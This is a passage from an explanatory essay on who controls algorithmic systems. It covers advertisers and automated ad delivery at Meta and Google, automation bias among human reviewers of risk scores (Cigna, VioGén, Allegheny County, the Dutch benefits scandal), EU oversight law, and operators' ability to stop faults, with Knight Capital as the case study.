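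The researchers described three attitudes in the written answers. "Tinkerers" want to adjust everything themselves, and some distrust Google's motives. "Instrumentalists" care about results and will accept automation if it delivers them. "Shepherds" let the algorithms work within limits, such as a maximum bid, but make the final decisions themselves. The survey covers how much control advertisers want and how much they think they have, which the researchers distinguish from what advertisers can actually do.

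### The same instructions, different audiences

Advertisers can set every available option and still not determine who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed this by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. In one experiment they advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. All the ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Audiences for housing ads with identical targeting ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

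Because the job ads competed for the same people at the same time, different levels of competition can't explain the gaps. Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures and predicting whom they would interest. To test this, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among American users, the audience was about 60% male when the hidden pictures were stereotypically interesting to men and about 45% male when they were stereotypically interesting to women. Viewers' reactions to the pictures can't explain this difference, because they couldn't see them.

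Budget alone changed who saw the ads. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% male at the lowest budgets to under 45% male at the highest. Other advertisers bid more for some groups of users than for others, so a low-budget ad tends to lose the auctions for the expensive groups.

An employer has some influence over who sees a job ad, because changing the picture or raising the budget changes the audience, but it can't ask for an equal number of men and women and reliably get it. Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people they reached but not their race, so an employer could notice a skew by sex but not one by race. Even the skew by sex was becoming harder to correct, because Facebook had agreed in a lawsuit settlement to ban targeting by age or gender for housing, job and credit ads. The ban was meant to stop advertisers from discriminating,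 but it also prevented them from buying a second ad aimed at women to make up for a skew that Facebook's system had caused.

### A remedy at the advertiser's expense

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over its housing ads and settled with the company in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and built a Variance Reduction System to bring the people who see a housing ad closer to the people eligible to see it. The settlement measures the gap as

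variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups, such as men and women. A group's delivered share is its share of the times Meta showed the ad. Its eligible share is its share of all ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience over the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% and an ad goes 90% to men, the variance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of the showings would have to move from men to women to match the eligible shares. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

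The system works by changing bids. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if an ad is reaching too many men, the system tries to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. The ads were for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, so they could not have been run without it for comparison. Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was usually small even without the system.

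These figures may overstate how well Meta's system works. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads run with the system on, which assumes that the system works. The test shows more directly that ads with very different content reached similar audiences once the system was on.

The system made delivery fairer, but on average it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues found that dividing the budget between groups instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense came from Meta's design and fairer delivery doesn't require it.

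The settlement also left gaps. Its measure of variance is based on showings instead of people, so Meta could achieve zero variance by showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it had much less effect there. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 43–44% Black when labelled as housing, 55–60% when labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no label. This comparison is weaker evidence than the housing result because it used a single ad shown to three audiences.

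The remedy made audiences fairer by giving Meta another decision to make on the advertiser's behalf. Advertisers can't see from their own accounts how the system changed their bids or what the changes cost, because Meta doesn't report either. An outside reviewer checked compliance, but Meta paid the reviewer and supplied the data, which left out costs. Court oversight of the settlement runs until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

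### What automated campaigns leave to the advertiser

Newer products combine most of these decisions in a single campaign. Google's Performance Max places ads across Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other services. Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. In *Explaining Advantage+*, Rijo (2026) writes that the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and materials such as pictures and text, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price.

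Google has recently given advertisers back some choices. Search Engine Journal's *Performance Max For Ecommerce In 2026* lists reports showing which Google services produce sales, and the ability to block ads for chosen search terms. In mid-2026 Google also began letting a limited group of advertisers keep their ads off partner search sites and its Display Network of outside websites. According to Digiday's *Google quietly gives ground on PMax controls*, ads still run on both by default, and some agencies that asked for the option didn't get it.

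The reports also cover more than they used to, although this can make them harder to interpret. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Product Reporting All Networks* says that Google's figures for individual products have covered every part of a Performance Max campaign since June 2026; previously they covered only some. An advertiser might therefore see a sudden jump in reported clicks even if the campaign hasn't changed.

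Meta, by contrast, has been reducing what advertisers can decide. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta told some advertisers they would no longer be able to exclude particular placements, such as Facebook search results, or whole apps. Meta did not say when the change would take effect. Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg's plan for advertisers to enter only a credit card number and a business goal. Meta has reportedly said this could happen by the end of 2026, but ad buyers expected it to take much longer. According to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026), a set of tools the company announced in June needs only context and guidance from the advertiser.

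Automation now extends to the content of ads. After an account update switched on a generative AI feature, Meta's software added an illustration to an ad that staff at the online bookseller Bookshop.org had designed. Bookshop.org then turned off all such features. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that Meta's new terms, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI changes, even when Meta switches the feature on. Rijo relies on the trade publication Adweek's reading of the terms and could not check the quoted passages. Advertisers already had to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims.

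Advertisers can opt out of Meta's automated features, but doing so takes work. One agency executive told Marketing Brew that her team was constantly looking for features Meta had turned on without telling them. Meta said that since March 2026 it has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of automated creative changes, instead of switching them back on for the next campaign. A large agency can check the settings as part of its routine work, but a small shop may not know that there is anything to check.

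### Do automated campaigns sell more?

Advertisers can accept all this and still argue that they have lost settings but not control, because they wanted more sales and are getting them. The evidence for this often comes from the companies that sell the tools. Exame's *Ecossistema de mídia do Google contribui com 41% das vendas* (2026) describes a study of advertisers in Brazil that found an 18% higher return for AI-based tools such as Performance Max. Google commissioned the study, which relied on statistical models of past sales, so the return may have been higher because the companies that used the tools were better at advertising.

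Google says that AI Max, a feature that shows ads for searches beyond those the advertiser's keywords would cover, brings about 14% more conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants) or conversion value at a similar cost per conversion. Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC's Data Reveals About AI Max Performance* reports that an independent analysis of more than 250 campaigns by the marketing firm Smarter Ecommerce found a median rise of 13% in conversion value, close to Google's claim, but also a median rise of 16% in cost per conversion. About 80% of the AI Max showings the firm analysed came from keywords that advertisers had set to "exact match", the narrowest setting.

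Whether that is a good deal depends on the advertiser's profit margin. Suppose a shop pays $10 in advertising for each of 100 sales, and with the new feature it pays $11.60 for each of 113 sales. Its advertising bill rises from $1,000 to about $1,311, so the 13 extra sales cost about $24 each. If the shop earns $20 on each sale before advertising, its profit falls from $1,000 to about $949. If it earns $30, its profit rises from $2,000 to about $2,079. The example is simplified, because Smarter Ecommerce measured the value of sales instead of their number, and its two medians may come from different campaigns.

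In another comparison, Performance Max did worse than other campaign types when they competed for the same traffic. Search Engine Journal cites this 2024 study of 24,702 campaigns by Optmyzr, which makes software for managing ads. The campaigns weren't randomly assigned, and Google has changed Performance Max since. Both firms also earn money from advertisers who want help managing their campaigns, so they aren't neutral either.

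### Sales the ads didn't cause

A deeper problem with all these results is that platforms generally credit an ad with a sale if the buyer saw or clicked on it beforehand. Someone who searches for a shop by name, clicks on its ad and buys a coat would often have bought it anyway. An automated system that maximises credited sales can therefore do well by showing ads to people who were already going to buy. Credited sales are then a proxy objective, much like clicks in a feed.

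To measure added sales, an advertiser withholds ads from a randomly chosen group and compares total sales across all channels. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that such a test recovers the true return on advertising because it doesn't depend on which channel gets the credit. Suppose a shop's ads can be shown to 100,000 people and are withheld from another 100,000. The first group makes 1,200 purchases and the second 1,000, a difference of 200, while the platform credits its ads with 600.

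| | Credited by the platform | Added, according to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 600 | 200 |
| Cost per sale, with $6,000 spent | $10 | $30 |
| Profit if each sale earns $20 before advertising | $6,000 | −$2,000 |

The shop would seem to be making $6,000 when it was losing $2,000. Such gaps do occur, but their size varies and companies rarely publish it. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) compares credited sales with the results of 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets and finds that the credited figures substantially overestimate what the ads added. It omits the actual amounts because they are commercially sensitive.

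Such tests are hard for small businesses. In the example, the estimate of 200 added sales has a margin of error of about 92 either way from chance alone. With a tenth as many people, the estimate would be 20 added sales with a margin of about 29, and the shop couldn't tell whether its ads had any effect. Large advertisers can run bigger tests, but they must give up some sales and pay for the engineering, so they won't test every campaign.

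Google has made testing easier. According to Search Engine Journal's *How Much Should You Spend Defending Your Brand In Google Ads?*, in October 2026 Google listed search and Performance Max campaigns among those that eligible advertisers can test without a Google representative. This could narrow the information gap a good deal, although advertisers would still rely on Google to help evaluate Google's own work. They can check the result by switching off their ads in randomly chosen regions and looking at their own sales records.

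### Fewer settings or less control?

Comparing ads with no ads shows whether advertising works, but not whether the advertiser was right to give up its settings. To test that, the advertiser would need to randomly assign regions to an automated campaign, a staff-managed campaign with the same budget, or no ads at all. If the automated campaign repeatedly added more profit than the staff-managed one, after counting the staff's wages, the advertiser would have gained control over its main goal by delegating. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

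Advertisers' spending also supports the reply, but it is weaker evidence. Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* cites a forecast that Meta will earn $243.46 billion from ads in 2026, overtaking Google, even though marketers still complain that they can't see how Advantage+ works. But advertisers who judge ads by the sales credited to them could keep buying ads that produce few extra sales. And if better targeting helps every shoe shop equally, the shops may bid against one another until most of the benefit goes to the platform. Rijo reports that Meta's quarterly ad revenue grew by 26%, due more to higher prices than to more ads. More effective ads would also sell at higher prices, so this doesn't show that advertisers are worse off.

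An advertiser that wants only profit can judge the result by profit alone, but others could sell more, or hire faster, and still lose control over something they care about. Bookshop.org also cared about who made its illustrations, and an employer may want to reach women as well as men. The instrumentalists in Salminen and colleagues' survey might accept less control in exchange for better results, but the tinkerers probably wouldn't.

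Even an advertiser interested only in profit needs to be able to change the results by changing its instructions. It could test this by telling the system to seek new customers instead of maximizing total sales, then checking its own records to see whether more of the buyers were new. Until it tries, it doesn't know whether it has this control, much as a user who likes her feed may never have found out whether she could change it.

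## Do human reviewers control the decisions they sign?

Reviewers seem to have more control than users or advertisers, because an output takes effect only after they approve it. A judge can release a defendant with a high risk score, and a police officer can protect a woman whose risk score is low. But this power is of little use to reviewers who can't tell which outputs are wrong, have no time to check, or are penalized for disagreeing.

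### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, describes the two mistakes that result. Reviewers make an error of commission by following incorrect advice, such as when police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition match. They make an error of omission by missing a problem the system didn't flag, such as an obvious threat to a woman whose risk score is low.

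Experts make these mistakes too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In research from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that police in London judged computer-generated face matches correct three times as often as they were. At that rate, if 20 of 100 matches were correct, officers would accept 60, and at least 40 of those would be wrong.

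Bengio and colleagues write that people may overlook signs of an error or regard the system's judgement as better than their own. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

People can also make the opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful system after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where there is a right answer, such as a fault in a machine. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, such as which defendants will be arrested again, where even the best system is sometimes wrong. We therefore can't assume that judges defer to risk scores just because pilots defer to cockpit warnings.

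### Skill, time and the price of disagreeing

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with whatever goes wrong, but people need the routine work to keep up their skills. The endoscopists who found fewer adenomas after continuous use of AI may be a recent example. Attention also suffers when errors are rare. A reviewer who sees 50 outputs a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will see an error about once in 20 working days, and has to check all the other outputs just as carefully to find it.

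Some reviewers have almost no time to check anything. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to HealthLeaders, which would take 20 hours at that speed. A lawsuit alleges that doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, so they may not have looked at each claim even for 1.2 seconds.

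Cigna defended the PxDx software as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, Healthcare Dive reports. The company also said it uses the software to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures, according to The Hospitalist. A computer may well be able to do that reliably, but then the software makes the decision and the doctor's signature has no effect on it.

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that a congressional committee chair saw the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx denials as a sign that patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't apply the success rate of appeals to all 300,000 denials. But a wrong denial is likely to stand if the patient doesn't appeal.

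Cigna also set time targets for cases that doctors reviewed individually. A later ProPublica report describes company dashboards from early 2022 with targets of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for a decision about leaving hospital. A doctor named Day recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. According to the report, Cigna threatened to fire her.

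Reviewers may face a subtler penalty if people blame them more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. Suppose a judge expects four times as much blame for releasing a high-scoring defendant who offends as for detaining one who would not have. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override the score only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong, because at 80% the expected blame is the same for either choice (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If she is 70% sure the score is wrong, she will still follow it, even though she has the formal power to override it.

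### How often police and judges disagree with risk scores

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. One of the best-known figures comes from VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. Officers answer questions about topics such as weapons and money problems, and a formula assigns a risk level. Women at higher levels may get regular patrols near their homes or a place in a shelter. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

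*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. It also cites a suggestion that they question the score less when their workload rises. At one point the audit changes the 95% of scores to "95% of police officers". The two claims differ because a 5% override rate could mean that every officer changes one score in 20, or that a few officers change many and the rest change none.

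A missed error can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These 55 deaths don't show on their own that officers should distrust the system, because most women get low scores. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) puts the share at about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases.

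If that share also held in earlier years, and "little risk" meant the same two levels, women with higher scores were killed more than four times as often as women with low ones. The difference in danger could be even larger, because high-scoring women got more protection. The score therefore seems to contain useful information, and an officer who usually follows it may be acting sensibly. The override rate doesn't show whether officers in those 55 cases had evidence that should have changed their minds.

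Green cites studies from several jurisdictions in which American judges frequently overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants, which increased detention. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe similar findings from Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the tool more often. These judges controlled individual decisions, but their overrides added inconsistency and bias.

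### Two reviewers who each override 50 outputs

Green found guidance, including some from the UK's data protection regulator, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers override the system too rarely. But reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, each "approve" or "refuse", and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 50 of the 1,000. Because there are only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong output corrects the decision, and overriding a right one makes the decision wrong.

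| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs changed | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions left | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed | 0% | 0.6% | 5% |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, the same as the Spanish police in 2014. Reviewer A removes 40 wrong decisions and reviewer B adds 40. Reviewer B changes 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, as we would expect from someone who picked 50 outputs at random without reading them.

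The last two rows of the table are better measures than the override rate. If *E* of *N* outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

wrong decisions after review = *E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*f*

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *c*/*f* is greater than (*N* − *E*)/*E*. Here (*N* − *E*)/*E* is 900/100, so a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. This threshold rises as the system makes fewer errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and reviewer A kept the same two rates, she would correct 4.5 errors on average and introduce 5.5, leaving 11 wrong decisions instead of 10.

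The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose the outputs were decisions to refuse police protection. Reviewer B's overrides would give protection to 45 women who didn't need it and 5 who did. If failing to protect a woman in danger is more than nine times as bad as protecting one who is safe, even these random overrides are worth making, provided the police have enough officers to protect both groups.

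### Testing reviewers with known errors

Calculating these shares requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in official decisions people often never find out. An operator can get around this by mixing outputs it knows are wrong into a reviewer's normal work and counting how many the reviewer corrects before any decision takes effect. For example, the system's output for a made-up file could misstate the defendant's age. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

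The test also needs made-up cases with correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It needs many cases too. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 23% to 68%. With 90 caught out of 200, the range narrows to about 38% to 52%. Even then, a planted error may be easier to spot than a real one, and reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual.

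Another test is to hide the system's output in some randomly chosen cases and measure how often reviewers still reach the same decision as the system. If they do so 95% of the time, a 95% agreement rate when they can see the output doesn't show that they defer to it. If they do so only 70% of the time, the output is changing many of their decisions. Researchers can see how many by asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the system's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this also reduces over-reliance.

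### When call workers saw the wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a planted-error test. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to "screen in", or investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

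In some cases, faulty database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's history, so the tool displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. They studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. The share of cases they screened in for investigation stayed at about 45% overall, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases that deserved the mandatory label. They also overrode the tool often, declining to investigate 34% of the cases it labelled mandatory and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

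That difference is fairly small, but workers did better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, and in 15% of the rest. The call workers had apparently recognised real problems rather than just opening more cases at random.

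De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the missing facts were still visible. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had time to inspect the data. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers not to check the records.

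The result may not apply to workers hired later, who would not have had the same practice without the tool. It also involved a fault that other records could reveal. If the model had instead given too much weight to a family's use of public services, the records would have matched the score and workers would have had nothing to compare it with. "Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, and even that score was an imperfect forecast. Workers weren't supposed to follow every score, so overriding a correct one was not necessarily a mistake.

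Whether reviewers catch an error can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A single figure for the share of errors caught can hide this difference.

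### The case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by automated means, some emphasise the reviewer's discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse, as with the judges who overrode scores to detain more people. None of the policies that require meaningful oversight defines it, and Green thinks the usual proposals for achieving it are weak. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm's wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

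Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may only support decisions that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, a score has to change some of them, and people often don't notice when a score has changed their decision.

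His second objection is that a reviewer's presence can make it easier to adopt a bad system. The public assumes that the reviewer will catch errors, and when the reviewer misses one, the blame falls on them instead of the agency that bought the software. For example, according to Eticas, a 2015 Spanish law requires safeguards such as audits for fully automated government actions. VioGén falls outside the law because an officer confirms each score, even though officers rarely change one.

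The Allegheny study shows that review can work, and Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors. There is also evidence that some kinds of support help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the system's answer was easy compared with solving the problem unaided. Checking might be that easy for a benefits decision that points to a particular payslip, but not for a forecast that a defendant will offend next year.

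The two positions are compatible in practice, because Green doesn't want to remove reviewers and leave the algorithms to decide. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that its form of review works, and get public approval before it starts. Review by the Allegheny workers might pass such a test, while Cigna's batch denials almost certainly wouldn't.

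The research on this question is weak. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most empirical studies of oversight are controlled experiments with artificial tasks and indirect measures. For example, people who judge made-up bail cases in an experiment don't have the workload of a real court or face the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Responsibility without control in the Dutch benefits scandal

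The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a person can be responsible for a check they cannot carry out. When the tax authority's risk model gave an application a high score, an official had to review the application by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the score was high. They could examine a family's documents, but could not judge whether the score was justified.

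By the measures above, such an official would probably catch few of the model's errors. An official who is told that an application is suspicious, but not why, may assume that an ordinary paperwork mistake is the reason. The developers knew which features raised the score, but the officials who decided individual cases did not. The tracing condition of meaningful human control is meant to rule out this kind of gap. The government accepted political responsibility and resigned in January 2021, long after the damage to thousands of families. Better review of the scores would not have prevented all of that damage, because harsh rules also made parents repay large sums over small mistakes.

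### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

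This leaves a way around the rule when one company calculates a score and another company's employee signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

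The court ruled that calculating the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The ruling still allows credit scores, but those that lenders rely on this heavily must now fit one of the exceptions.

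The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A threshold based on agreement alone would have the same weakness as the override rate. A lender could stay below the threshold by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, like reviewer B. A lender that examined every file carefully might exceed it because its decisions usually agreed with the score. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be a better test of how strongly a lender relies on it.

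The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text that member states discussed in early 2026 appeared to drop the change.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border control.

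Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or should at least be shared. It falls on the system's provider, which controls the interface and instructions. But the organisation using the system controls the workload, the training and the consequences of disagreeing with it, which also cause the bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent reviewers, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. A provider could also try to meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual, which would do little to help a reviewer who has four minutes per case.

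Enforcement is difficult too, because a single wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI. Such standards could require planted-error tests, so that regulators could check more than whether a reviewer and an override button exist.

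These protections are among the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were postponed by an amendment that took effect that July. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in sensitive areas that are on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

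## Can the companies that run these systems correct and stop them?

In principle, operators have more control than anyone else because they can change the code behind every output, while a reviewer can only reject outputs one at a time. To use that control, operators have to notice when a system goes wrong, stop the fault before it does much damage, and make changes that have the intended effect, all without losing more than they can bear.

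### Four things to measure

Detection time runs from the first faulty output until someone who can act on the fault recognises it. Stopping time runs from then until the faulty outputs end, whether the operator repairs the system or switches it off. If a fault does *h* dollars of harm an hour, then

harm = *h* × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose a fault costs users $1,000 an hour, goes unnoticed for nine days and takes one more day to stop. The total harm is $240,000. Halving the stopping time would save $12,000, and halving the detection time would save $108,000. This calculation assumes a constant rate of harm, so it understates the benefit of detecting and stopping a fault faster when the fault spreads.

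Predictability is the share of changes whose measured effect falls within the range that the operator's engineers predicted. If the engineers are 90% sure of each range, about 36 of 40 effects should fall within the predicted ranges. If only 24 do, the engineers understand the system less well than they think. They could score well by predicting uselessly wide ranges, so the width of the ranges matters too.

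The cost of stopping includes lost revenue, broken contracts and the work of restarting. The earlier cost threshold assumed that the operator knows how much harm an error does, but operators often have to decide before they know. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a fault is costing $1 million a minute, and they need 15 minutes to find out. If stopping now costs *C*, waiting costs 0.2 × ($15 million + *C*) on average, because they will have to stop anyway if the fault is real. Stopping immediately is therefore cheaper whenever *C* is below $3.75 million, even though there is probably no fault.

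### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, is one of the most detailed public records of such a failure. It reconstructs what happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that used software called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges.

| Time | Event |
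|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system sends the first of 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled" |
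| 9:30 am | The market opens, and senior staff see large unexpected positions |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the fault worse |

The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. On the eighth server, the switch therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

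The detection time depends on what counts as detection. Emails that pointed to the problem began 89 minutes before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the symptom, a set of unexplained positions, almost immediately. They could not quickly find the source because the account holding those positions also held trades from elsewhere. A record of detection should therefore give separate times for the symptom and the cause.

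Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but nothing stopped the orders when positions exceeded it. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to react. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists late indicators like this among the ways a control loop can fail.

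The engineers removed the newly installed code, which is often a sensible first response to a fault. This restored an older version that contained the fault, so orders began to activate Power Peg on the other seven servers as well. Although the engineers could change the code within minutes, they could not predict the effect.

Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market and had a strong financial reason to do so, but it had no procedure for halting the system and no guidance on when staff should disconnect it. The SEC's order does not estimate what a few minutes' disconnection would have cost. The cost would probably have been well below the roughly $10 million a minute Knight was losing, since SMARS handled about 1% of US share trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

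### The ranking change Facebook could have undone
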